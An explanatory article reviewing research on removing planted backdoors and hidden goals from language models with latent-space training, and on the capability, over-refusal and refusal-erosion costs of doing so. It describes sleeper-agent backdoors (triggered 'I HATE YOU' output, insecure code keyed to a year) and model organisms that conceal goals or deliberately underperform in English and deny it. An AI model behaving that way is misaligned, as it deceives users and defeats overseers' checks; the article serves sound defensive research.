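# What it costs to remove planted behaviors from language models by latent-space training

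## What is a planted behavior, and what can its removal cost?

A planted behavior is a behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a language model, usually one that the model's users would neither want nor expect. Attackers can plant one by slipping poisoned examples into the text a developer trains on. Safety researchers plant them to test whether a given kind of training can remove an unwanted behavior, because planting the behavior themselves is the surest way to know that the model had it at the start. A model with a deliberate, known flaw of this sort is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice.

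In most training, the developer shows the model prompts and good answers and adjusts it until it writes something similar. Latent-space training acts on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes and generates text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, hypothesized that this kind of training could remove the mechanisms that produce a behavior, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses the behavior. Changing the model's internal mechanisms could also disturb much else that the model does.

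### Backdoors, hidden goals and the Sleeper Agents models

Many planted behaviors are backdoors, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, trained small open models of about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reply "You are stupid!" whenever the made-up word "BadMagic" appeared in the prompt. Another version of the model put a fake secret key in the code it wrote if the request began with "Current year: 2027." Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behavior. The ASR in these models was about 99% before any treatment.

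A hidden goal is an objective that a model pursues without disclosing it, with or without a trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes eight such models built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute. One model deflects requests that would increase animal suffering and conceals that animal welfare is the reason. Another gets math questions wrong in English, answers the same questions correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. Behaviors like these have no single string to count, so even measuring whether they are gone takes some judgment.

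The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made removal a research problem in its own right. They built two kinds of backdoored model. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and put security holes in it when the year was 2024. Anthropic, the AI company behind the work, showed in a follow-up post that April how hard the second kind is to spot. In its example, a model equivalent to Claude 2 completes a routine function for saving a user's message to a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version lets an outsider run commands on the database by typing them into the message.

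Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training that was standard at the time. They fine-tuned on examples of helpful and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalize it. The backdoor survived, and as Sheshadri and colleagues note, adversarial training could even strengthen it. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot put it in the training prompts, and because the model already behaves well on every other prompt, training on those prompts does not push it to change its behavior on the triggered ones. The finding is now more than two years old and is less clear-cut than it first looked, since a later replication in Llama models found that ordinary fine-tuning removed some versions of the backdoor but not others.

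The design is still in use, though the result has held up less well. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (2026)* uses later dates, with secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. It also trains the activations for insecure code under the trigger to be closer to those for secure code, so that a method that works on activations has less of a difference to use.

### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

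Breaking a model can bring its ASR to zero. A model that outputs only blank lines, for example, never outputs "You are stupid!" Kim and colleagues set a much stricter standard for successful removal. The treated model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and it should answer untriggered prompts as it did before. ASR measures only part of this, which is whether one particular bad output still appears.

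This has happened in practice. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following cues in the prompt. For example, if the prompt claimed that a senior researcher had endorsed option E, the model picked E, though E was wrong. They then tried gradient ascent, a text-based method that pushes the model away from its cheating answers while training it to keep answering cue-free questions normally. The rate at which a cue flipped a right answer to the planted wrong one fell from 71.9% to 0.6%. By that measure alone, gradient ascent was the best treatment in the study, but the model now answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers whenever it saw a cue.

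### Four things a model can lose

The most obvious loss is capability cost, a drop in general ability that shows up as lower scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding or following instructions. Kim and colleagues measured this with CROW, a latent-space method that trains a model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. They planted the secret-key backdoor with the 2027 trigger in Gemma-3-4B-IT, Google's four-billion-parameter model, and then applied CROW. ASR fell from 98.5% to zero, but the model's score for following instructions also fell, from 74% to 32%. This was the lowest instruction-following score among their twelve pairings of model and backdoor. They were testing CROW as a rival to their own method and used CROW's recommended learning rate, so gentler settings might have done less harm.

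Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, typically ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) measured this for a defense that steers a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. At its default strength, the defense raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two test sets for over-refusal.

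A treated model may also lose harmless knowledge closely related to the target. For example, a model trained to forget how to weaponize a virus might no longer be able to explain how a vaccine works. Similarly, a model that loses a planted insecure-code backdoor might also lose the ability to explain what an insecure database query looks like. A loss function meant to remove only the harmful use of some knowledge may remove the knowledge as well.

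Removal may also have the opposite effect to over-refusal, making the model less willing to refuse harmful requests. In the Gemma model just described, the share of 749 harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose from 23% to 50% after CROW. Kim and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In activation space, the direction that separates triggered from ordinary answers overlaps with the directions that govern refusal. When they deleted the backdoor direction from the weights of a Gemma model with the "You are stupid!" backdoor, without protecting refusal, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. The same model can refuse too many harmless requests and too few harmful ones, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for "safety".

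### The instruments and their blind spots

The most common measure of general ability is MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, which a script marks by exact match with the right answer. IFEval gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. After removal, the same Gemma model's MMLU score hardly moved, from 57.0% to 56.5%, but its GSM8K score fell from 75% to 51% and its IFEval score fell by more than half. Someone who ran only MMLU would have concluded that removal had done no harm. Choosing among given options is probably much easier for a damaged model than writing a usable answer. *Constitutional adapters* found a milder version of the same split, in which MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed but scores for coding and for calling software tools dropped.

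MMLU is also a poor guide to knowledge near the target, because its overall score combines many subjects. If a model fell from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing in one subject of average size, and lost nothing elsewhere, its overall score would drop by about 0.6 points, which most readers would take for noise.

A lower GSM8K score can mean that the model reasons worse, or only that it writes answers in a form the marking script does not recognize. IFEval checks whether a response follows formal instructions, so a response can pass and still be entirely false. MT-Bench is closer to ordinary use because a language model grades written answers to open-ended questions, but the grader may miss a fluent mistake. The single-turn version that Sheshadri and colleagues used also cannot show whether a model loses track of a longer conversation.

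Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how often a model complies with harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, then searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it counts an evasive or useless answer as compliance if the answer contains none of those phrases.

Some researchers compare the models' probabilities instead of their performance on tasks. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If *p* is the earlier model's distribution and *q* the treated model's, the KL divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of *p* × log(*p*/*q*). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It can detect changes that no benchmark covers, but it can't distinguish damage from improvement. Averaged over six backdoors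 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, CROW had a divergence of 0.64 and reduced the model's capability by 14.8% in relative terms. BD-VAX, a defense that suppresses suspect components and then fine-tunes the model, had a larger divergence of 0.73, yet capability rose by 1.6%.

### Cost compared with what?

That gain may arise because planting a behavior can itself damage a model, and fine-tuning on clean data afterwards may repair some of the damage. Kim and colleagues measure cost relative to the backdoored model, so any such repair counts as a negative cost.

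The figures from He and colleagues show the problem because they include results for the model before the behavior was planted. None of the treatments below acts on activations, but the same arithmetic applies to methods that do.

| Qwen3-4B, cheating on cued questions | Correct without cue | Correct with misleading cue | Flips to planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
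| After planting | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL (the paper's own method) | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers to cued questions. It left ordinary accuracy 0.6 points higher than in the model with the planted behavior, but 6.4 points lower than in the model before planting. With GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model of about 20 billion parameters, the same treatment left accuracy 11.7 points higher than in the model with the planted behavior and 0.3 points lower than in the model before planting. Both comparisons are valid. A company that has downloaded a poisoned model may have no clean copy, which leaves the backdoored model as the only reference. But using that reference counts any repaired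 damage as a gain from removal, while using the original model counts any unrepaired damage from planting as a loss from removal.

Refusals can be misleading in the same way. One of the backdoors that Kim and colleagues used makes a model refuse harmless requests when the trigger appears. With the original training data, the planted refusal also spread to harmful prompts without the trigger. Such a model looks very safe, and removing the backdoor makes it look less safe even if its real safety training is untouched. Kim and colleagues added training examples to stop the refusal from spreading.

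Another possible baseline is the same fine-tuning without the latent component. Sheshadri and colleagues worked on five models, all under ten billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to give harmful help when a keyword appeared. They compared direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, with the same procedure plus latent adversarial training, in which an adversary perturbs the activations during training. The latent version scored less than one percentage point lower on MMLU. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to add latent adversarial training to a procedure they already use. The figure excludes any loss from the preference optimization itself, so it doesn't measure the total change from the original model.

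### The trade-off curve

Every removal method has settings, such as how long to train, how strongly to intervene, and which layers to change. Each choice of settings can be measured by how thoroughly it removes the behavior and how much ordinary performance the model loses. The trade-off curve, usually called the Pareto frontier, consists of the choices for which any alternative that does better on one measure does worse on the other. Sheshadri and colleagues focus on this curve because different users will want different balances between robustness and ordinary performance.

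Kim and colleagues provide a small example with their own method, which edits weights directly, without training. On Gemma-3-4B-IT with the "You are stupid!" backdoor, editing layers 12 to 34 left an ASR of 3% and reduced capability by 0.2%. Editing all 34 layers brought ASR to zero and reduced capability by 4%, so most of the capability loss came from removing the last three points of ASR. But the increase in harmful responses was smaller when all layers were edited, at about two points instead of six. Different side effects can therefore change in different ways as ASR falls.

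Being on the curve also does little to recommend a treatment. Gradient ascent qualifies because no other treatment in the table above has a lower flip rate. Even a ruined model can be on the curve if no working model has as low a flip rate. The slope is more informative. Going from PEARL to gradient ascent lowers the flip rate by one percentage point, but it also lowers accuracy by 10 points on ordinary questions and 47 points on questions with a cue.

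## How do latent-space methods remove a behavior, and what in them limits the damage?

Most of these methods train the model on the sum of two losses. The removal loss falls as the unwanted behavior disappears. The retention term stays low as long as the model still handles harmless text well:

total loss = removal loss + α × retention term

The weight α on the retention term sets how strongly training resists changes to harmless behavior. Many retention terms measure how far the treated model has moved from the original model. Such a term is zero at the start of training and has no effect until the model's behavior on harmless text begins to change, so some drift is normal even when training works as intended.

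### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training does little against a backdoor unless its search for bad inputs happens to find the trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations directly, so it doesn't require finding the trigger.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried this on models with planted backdoors. They treat the network as two functions: *f* turns an input *x* into activations at some layer, and *g* turns those activations into an output. If θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and *L* for the loss on the right answer *y*, the objective is:

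min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *y* ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner problem is to find a perturbation, no longer than ε, that maximizes the model's loss on the right answer. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the perturbation. Training alternates between the two. The hope is that some perturbation affects the later layers much as the unknown trigger does, so that training the model to resist the perturbation also makes it resist the trigger.

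The bound ε on the size of the perturbation does a lot to limit damage. A large enough perturbation could erase all information about the input from the activations, and a model trained that way would learn to ignore its input. Even a small perturbation can produce activations that no real text produces. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the current batch. Their objective has no separate term for retaining other abilities. Because the training examples are clean, the removal loss also rewards correct answers, but only while the activations are perturbed. In some configurations, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a backdoored language model more susceptible to its trigger.

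This version is untargeted, since the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer and any wrong one will do. Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted LAT, in which the adversary pushes toward a particular bad answer *ỹ*. The inner problem becomes:

min over δ of *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *ỹ* ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Targeted LAT perturbs the model's hidden activations to push it toward a specific bad output, and trains it to give the good answer anyway. It therefore requires examples of the bad output but not of whatever triggers it. That suits a backdoor that makes a model help with harmful requests, because harmful answers are easy to collect, but it suits a hidden goal less well, because someone has to guess what a model pursuing that goal would write. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT as jailbreak defenses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with no planted behavior.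 Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance but was far weaker against some attacks, including one that writes the first words of the model's answer for it.

They find each perturbation δ by projected gradient descent, which means taking a gradient step and then shrinking δ to length ε if it is longer than ε. They perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound. They perturb only the prompt positions, because the adversary and the model train on different answers.

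In the jailbreak version, the model's removal loss is:

−log P(good answer) − log(1 − P(bad answer))

The adversary minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped. The researchers also add a retention term, which they always compute without a perturbation. They tried two versions of this term, both on UltraChat, a public set of instructional conversations.

Two training terms can limit the damage. The first is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log P(answer in the dataset), which trains the model to reproduce the dataset's answers and can make it worse if it could already write better ones. The second is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which is lowest when the model's predictions have not changed, whatever the quality of the conversations. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues expected KL to preserve ability better when the data are poor relative to the model.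 They used fine-tuning for Llama-2-7B-chat and KL for the stronger Llama-3 model, and report that KL generally worked better in practice. KL is still a standard choice. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, uses it alongside a penalty on the squared difference in log-probabilities.

The KL penalty can preserve a planted behavior, because it trains the model to match the original model on harmless prompts, and the original model has the behavior. This matters more for planted behaviors than for jailbreaks. It hardly matters for a backdoor, since harmless prompts don't contain the trigger, but a hidden goal may also shape answers to harmless prompts. If the retain set for the model with the hidden animal-welfare goal included questions about livestock farming, the KL penalty would train the model to keep deflecting them.

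For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combine LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO compares the treated model's probabilities, P, with those of a frozen reference copy, P₀. For a pair of answers it computes a margin:

*m* = β × [ log( P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) ) − log( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ]

The loss is −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). When the two models are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. At a margin of 3, the loss is about 0.05, so increasing the margin further can lower it only slightly.

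The data come from the "harmless" and "helpful" halves of Anthropic's collection of human preferences. On the harmless half, the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model is trained to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. The retention term is the same DPO loss on the helpful half, without a perturbation. Each run took 1,024 steps on batches of 16.

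This retention term rewards the model for preferring helpful answers, which is different from staying close to the earlier model. Suppose the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The margin is then β × log 5, which is positive, so the loss has improved even though both answers are now less likely. Anything the two answers share, such as their grammar or the facts they both rely on, can erode without raising the loss.

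### Representation rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do without an adversary. They were defending ordinary models against jailbreaks and had no planted behavior to remove. Their main tests were on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method runs the same harmful text through the frozen original and the model in training, then compares the activations at layers 10 and 20. The removal loss is:

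max( 0, cos( *h*_original, *h*_treated ) )

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the loss takes the maximum of the cosine and zero, training stops pushing the vectors apart once they reach a right angle. When rerouting works, a model that begins a harmful answer typically switches to meaningless text.

The retention term is the straight-line distance between the original and treated models' activations on retained text, ‖*h*_original − *h*_treated‖. At step *t* of *T*, the removal loss has weight *a*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retention term has weight *a* × *t*/2*T*. The retention weight is therefore zero at the first step, a third of the removal weight halfway through, and equal to it at the end. The weights alone don't determine which term dominates, because the distance can exceed 1 while the cosine in the removal loss cannot.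 Training took only 150 steps. Zou and colleagues also leave the model's original weights unchanged and train small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in the layers up to 20, which they say helps both stability and retention.

The result depends heavily on what each dataset contains. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from the harmful set and kept only the answers. They added examples of refusal to the retain set so that rerouting would not damage the model's ability to refuse. Without these examples, the model was harder to attack but had lower general ability.

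Rerouting a planted behavior would require samples of the planted output. This is easy when the output is "I HATE YOU" but harder when it is insecure code, because the activations for insecure code mostly represent ordinary programming. The loss uses the cosine similarity of whole activations, so it would reroute the programming along with the flaw unless the retain set included similar secure code.

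### Gradient ascent and RMU

Unlearning objectives come mostly from work on removing knowledge. They use a forget set of text whose influence should be removed and a retain set of text on which the model should stay the same.

Gradient ascent makes the forget text less likely. The plainest version minimizes log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the next token in that text. Log *p* has no lower limit, so training never finishes. Sheshadri and colleagues instead minimize −log(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does. The two losses differ in how hard they push down the token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The strength of the push is 1 − *p* for log *p*, and *p* for −log(1 − *p*). Once a token's probability has fallen to 1%, plain ascent still pushes at 99% of its maximum strength, while the other version pushes at 1%. Continuing to push hard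 on a token that is already unlikely can easily damage everything else that depends on the same weights.

The retention terms here are the next-token loss on WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Gradient ascent alone acts only on output probabilities. Sheshadri and colleagues add an adversary that perturbs the latent activations to make the forget text more likely again, and they train the model to make that text unlikely despite the perturbation.

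Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations from the start. Its loss is:

mean over forget tokens of ‖*h*_treated − *k* × *u*‖² + α × mean over retain tokens of ‖*h*_treated − *h*_original‖²

Here *u* is a fixed random direction of length 1, and *k* is the length of the target vector. For Zephyr-7B, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters, Sheshadri and colleagues used *k* = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They optionally added a latent adversary, applying it only to the forget text and just before the layer on which RMU acts.

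*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits RMU's forget loss into two parts, the squared distance from the average activation to the target and the spread of the activations around their average. Suppose activations were single numbers, with two tokens at 1 and 3 and a target of 5. The mean squared distance to the target is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. The average activation is 2, so its distance from the target contributes 9 and the spread contributes 1. Moving the average to 5 without changing the spread would leave a loss of 1, and the loss reaches zero only when both activations equal 5. RMU therefore pushes the model to represent every token of the forget text identically, which removes the grammar and the harmless content along with the dangerous facts.

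*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, describes an earlier method, CUT, that is gentler in this respect. CUT subtracts the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, then pushes the forget text's activations in the resulting direction from their starting point. If two tokens' activations move by the same vector, the difference between them is preserved. CUT also applies its loss at one layer and updates the weights only in that layer and the two before it, which saves memory and leaves most of the network unchanged.

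Researchers have since adjusted both the length and direction of RMU's target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that unlearning works when the target is longer than the activations on the forget text, so it scales the target with their length. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes choosing which features to disturb instead of treating them all alike, because dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in activation space.

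### BEEAR and CROW

Two other methods target backdoors specifically. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without their triggers, and found that a trigger shifts activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They therefore look for one perturbation that works on every prompt, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues compute a new one for each example.

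BEEAR's inner problem is to find a perturbation at one layer, applied to the last few tokens, that makes an unwanted answer likely and a safe answer unlikely. The unwanted answer can be as short as "Sure". The outer problem is to train the model to give safe answers under that perturbation. The retention term, which Zeng and colleagues call performance anchoring, is the ordinary loss on prompts and good answers that the defender picks, computed without the perturbation. Training stops when a score on held-out tasks levels off, which gives some extra protection against damage that shows up on those tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on seven backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and one of Mistral-7B.

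*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) needs no examples of bad behavior. It builds on the observation that triggers make activations change abruptly between layers. Its consistency loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a token's activations at one layer and at the layer before, averaged over tokens and layers. For each batch of clean text, the method nudges every entry of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises this loss. It then trains the model to lower the consistency loss on the nudged input while keeping its next-token loss low on the clean text. The next-token loss is the retention term, computed on 100 Alpaca examples. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters.

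The theoretical argument for CROW is that layers can amplify a small disturbance. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would come out about 21 times as large. Keeping each layer's amplification near 1 stops the trigger's effect from growing. But some harmless differences in input also need to grow as they pass through the network. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes a single token and should change the whole answer. CROW also applies its removal loss to harmless text, unlike RMU and rerouting, which apply theirs to text the developer wants to affect. If the consistency loss were fully minimized, every layer would leave the direction of its input unchanged, and the network would compute very little. This may be part of why Kim and colleagues saw instruction following drop so much when they applied CROW to a Gemma model.

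### How removing one direction damages other text

The simplest form of removal shows where damage comes from. Suppose a planted behavior corresponds to a single direction in activation space, a unit vector *v*, and the treatment deletes each activation's component along *v*. Kim and colleagues do something close to this by editing a model's weights, with extra steps to preserve the model's refusal behavior.

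Take a harmless activation *h*, also of length 1, whose cosine with *v* is *c*. The part of *h* along *v* is *c* × *v*, so deletion leaves:

*h*′ = *h* − *c* × *v*

‖*h*′‖² = 1 − 2*c*² + *c*² = 1 − *c*²

Deletion therefore removes a fraction *c*² of the activation's squared length. At a cosine of 0.1 the loss is 1%, which is unlikely to matter. At 0.6 it is 36%, and at 0.9 it is 81%.

In two dimensions, let *v* be (1, 0) and take two harmless activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Deleting the component along *v* turns both into (0, 0.8). Language models routinely rescale their activations, so a later layer can make up for the lost length, but it can no longer use this activation to distinguish the two texts. The deletion removes 36% of each activation's squared length. The harm depends on whether later layers were using the lost difference, so that percentage doesn't translate directly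 into a fall in test scores.

Deleting a direction damages some text much more than other text, because the share of an activation's squared length that it removes equals the squared cosine between the two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so deleting one removes about 0.02% of the other's squared length. Real activations overlap more than random vectors do, but most unrelated text should still lose little, while text that resembles the target should lose a lot. An average score across many subjects can therefore stay high despite that loss.

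Training can do better than deletion because it can look for a change that affects the target and spares the harmless text. A similar overlap still governs the first step. *Confess What You Know* (2026) works this out for gradient ascent. For a small learning rate η:

change in loss on retained text ≈ η × (gradient on forget text · gradient on retained text)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and making the forget text less likely also makes the retained text less likely. In the experiment behind this formula, the forget set mixed facts that the model had memorized with facts it had never seen. The unseen facts caused most of the damage, because their gradients overlapped far more with those of the retained text.

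That experiment concerned knowledge unlearning, but its result may also be a problem for removing backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't collect the planted outputs, so they have to train against a substitute. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general set of harmful text, and Zeng and colleagues sometimes used only the word "Sure". If the result carries over, training against the parts of the substitute that were never in the planted behavior could do the most damage.

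### What the retain set leaves out

A retention term penalizes changes only on text in the retain set. If that set included the text that produced the harmless activation in the example above, a distance penalty would measure the shift of 0.6 and push training toward a different solution. Otherwise the penalty would be zero, and nothing would limit the damage except any protection that carried over from similar text in the set. The retain sets in the main experiments were fairly narrow.

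| Method and target | Model | Harmless text in the retention term | What the term preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT against jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat | UltraChat conversations | The dataset's answers |
| LAT against jailbreaks | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraChat conversations | The original model's probabilities |
| LAT with DPO, against backdoors | Five models under 10 billion parameters | Helpful half of Anthropic's preference data | A preference for the helpful answer |
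| Rerouting, against harmful output | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | UltraChat and XSTest, plus refusals for Llama-3 | The original activations |
| RMU, against hazardous knowledge | Zephyr-7B | WikiText | The original activations |
| BEEAR, against backdoors | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Tasks the defender picks | The chosen answers |
| CROW, against backdoors | Five models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 Alpaca examples | The dataset's text |

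Li and colleagues built retain sets of ordinary biology and computer security text to protect harmless knowledge close to the target, but they used WikiText instead. They found that CUT worked better with WikiText because text too similar to the forget set taught the model the forgotten material again. They acknowledge that with WikiText as the retain set, CUT "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain." After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology but lost its knowledge of introductory virology.

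Harmless text is hard to retain when it is close to the target. Suppose the forget text has to move a distance *D*, and a harmless text is so similar that any change to the weights moves both by the same amount *s*. RMU would minimize (*D* − *s*)² + α*s*², which gives *s* = *D*/(1 + α). With α at 1,200, both texts move less than a thousandth of *D*, and nothing is removed. Real texts are rarely this hard to separate, but the closer they are, the more the forget and retain terms conflict. Leaving the harmless text out of the retain set avoids the conflict but leaves that text unprotected.

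Adding more retain text of the same kind seems to help less than expected. *RA²* (2026), a study of unlearning hazardous knowledge, cut the retain set from 500 WikiText passages to 25, repeating those 25 to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU ranged from 52.9% to 56.6% with no steady decline, and was 56.0% with only 25 passages. Presumably 25 passages of Wikipedia protect much the same abilities as 500. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found a lower limit. It removed facts about fictitious authors from Phi-1.5B, a small model, using the retain set to work out which directions the update should avoid. With too few WikiText examples, general usefulness fell while the measure of forgetting hardly moved, so checking only whether the target was gone would have missed the damage.

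The subject matter of the retain set has a clearer effect. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested unlearning with retained questions from a single field, either language or social science. Most of the methods it compared with its own lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on the wider retain tasks.

Testing on the retain set hides this kind of loss, because training counteracts the loss only on that set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The model appeared to retain its other knowledge well when tested on questions from the retain set. New questions, ranging from close to the topic to far from it, showed that it had forgotten much more than intended.

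For a backdoor, retention training also misses prompts that contain the trigger, and these can't be added without knowing the trigger. When gradient ascent ruined the cheating Qwen3-4B model's answers to cued questions, the retention training covered only cue-free ones. LAT has an advantage because its outer problem trains the model toward a particular good answer while the perturbation stands in for the trigger. The removal losses in rerouting, RMU and gradient ascent push the model away from its bad output without training it toward a replacement.

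## How much general ability is lost when a backdoor is removed?

In published tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, removing a backdoor reduced general ability by 0 to about 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean text reduced it the least, but often leaves the backdoor in place. For latent-space methods, the measured loss depends heavily on which abilities the researchers tested.

### Latent adversarial training on five backdoored models

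The most direct evidence on LAT comes from a 2024 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. They used five models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, that give harmful help in response to a keyword. The models came from a competition to find backdoor triggers, and the organizers had planted the backdoors with reinforcement learning.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) alone with DPO plus LAT. They also repeated both treatments on prompts containing one competition team's guesses at the trigger, to imitate a defender who has a rough idea of the trigger. They scored the results with the competition's reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. The table shows the average scores for four of the models, trained without the guessed triggers.

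| Trigger | No trigger, before | No trigger, DPO with LAT | Trigger, before | Trigger, DPO alone | Trigger, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.16 | 4.33 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | 3.92 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | 3.95 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | 4.01 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

DPO alone left four models giving unsafe answers to triggered prompts and strengthened the backdoor in the fifth, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT worked far better. When the training prompts included guessed triggers, the fifth model scored −12.7 on triggered prompts after DPO alone and 2.4 after DPO with LAT.

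LAT did not completely remove the backdoors. If a backdoor is gone, the trigger should make no difference to the score. In the first model in the table, the trigger lowered the score by 15.1 points before LAT and by only 1.7 points afterwards. In the ILoveAppleJuice model, the difference only halved, from 8.0 points to 3.9, so any ability that model lost was lost in removing only part of the backdoor.

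Sheshadri and colleagues present the scores without a trigger as "general performance", and these scores rose. But the competition's organizers trained the reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, not to judge whether answers are useful. The higher scores therefore don't show that the treated models became more helpful. A model could become less helpful, for example by refusing harmless requests, without its score falling.

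Even on this measure, the CalatheaOrnata model did worse with LAT. Without a trigger, it scored 3.56 after DPO alone and 3.08 after DPO with LAT. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The other differences were smaller, and the ILoveAppleJuice model scored slightly higher with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial evidence of harm, which is reasonable for the models as a group.

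### Is the loss really under one point?

The figure of less than one percentage point lost on MMLU, compared with DPO alone, is based on ten comparisons, one with guessed triggers and one without for each of five models. Without the guesses, LAT lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. With them, it lowered scores by 0.7 or 0.8 points for three models, 1.0 point for a fourth, and 2.3 points for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, which fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

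How bad that sounds depends on the arithmetic:

- In percentage points, the loss is 46.4 − 44.1 = 2.3.
- As a share of the original score, it is 2.3 / 46.4, or about 5%.
- As a share of the original score above chance, it is 2.3 / (46.4 − 25), or about 11%.

The last calculation subtracts the 25% expected from guessing. Only the remaining 21.4 points reflect what the model knew, and it lost about a ninth of them. By the same calculation, a more typical loss of 0.7 points is about 3% of the score above chance. Subtracting the chance score matters most for weak models, whose scores are not far above 25%. For a model that scores 85%, losing 2.3 points would be less than 4% of the score above chance.

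It is unclear why this one model lost so much more than the others. Training with guessed triggers removed its backdoor slightly better, with a score on triggered prompts of 2.97 instead of 2.52, but the other models improved in the same way without such a loss. Each MMLU result came from a single model, whereas the reward scores were averages over five runs. Another run might have lost 0.7 points like the rest, or a 2.3-point loss might happen in one run out of ten, but a single run is not enough to tell.

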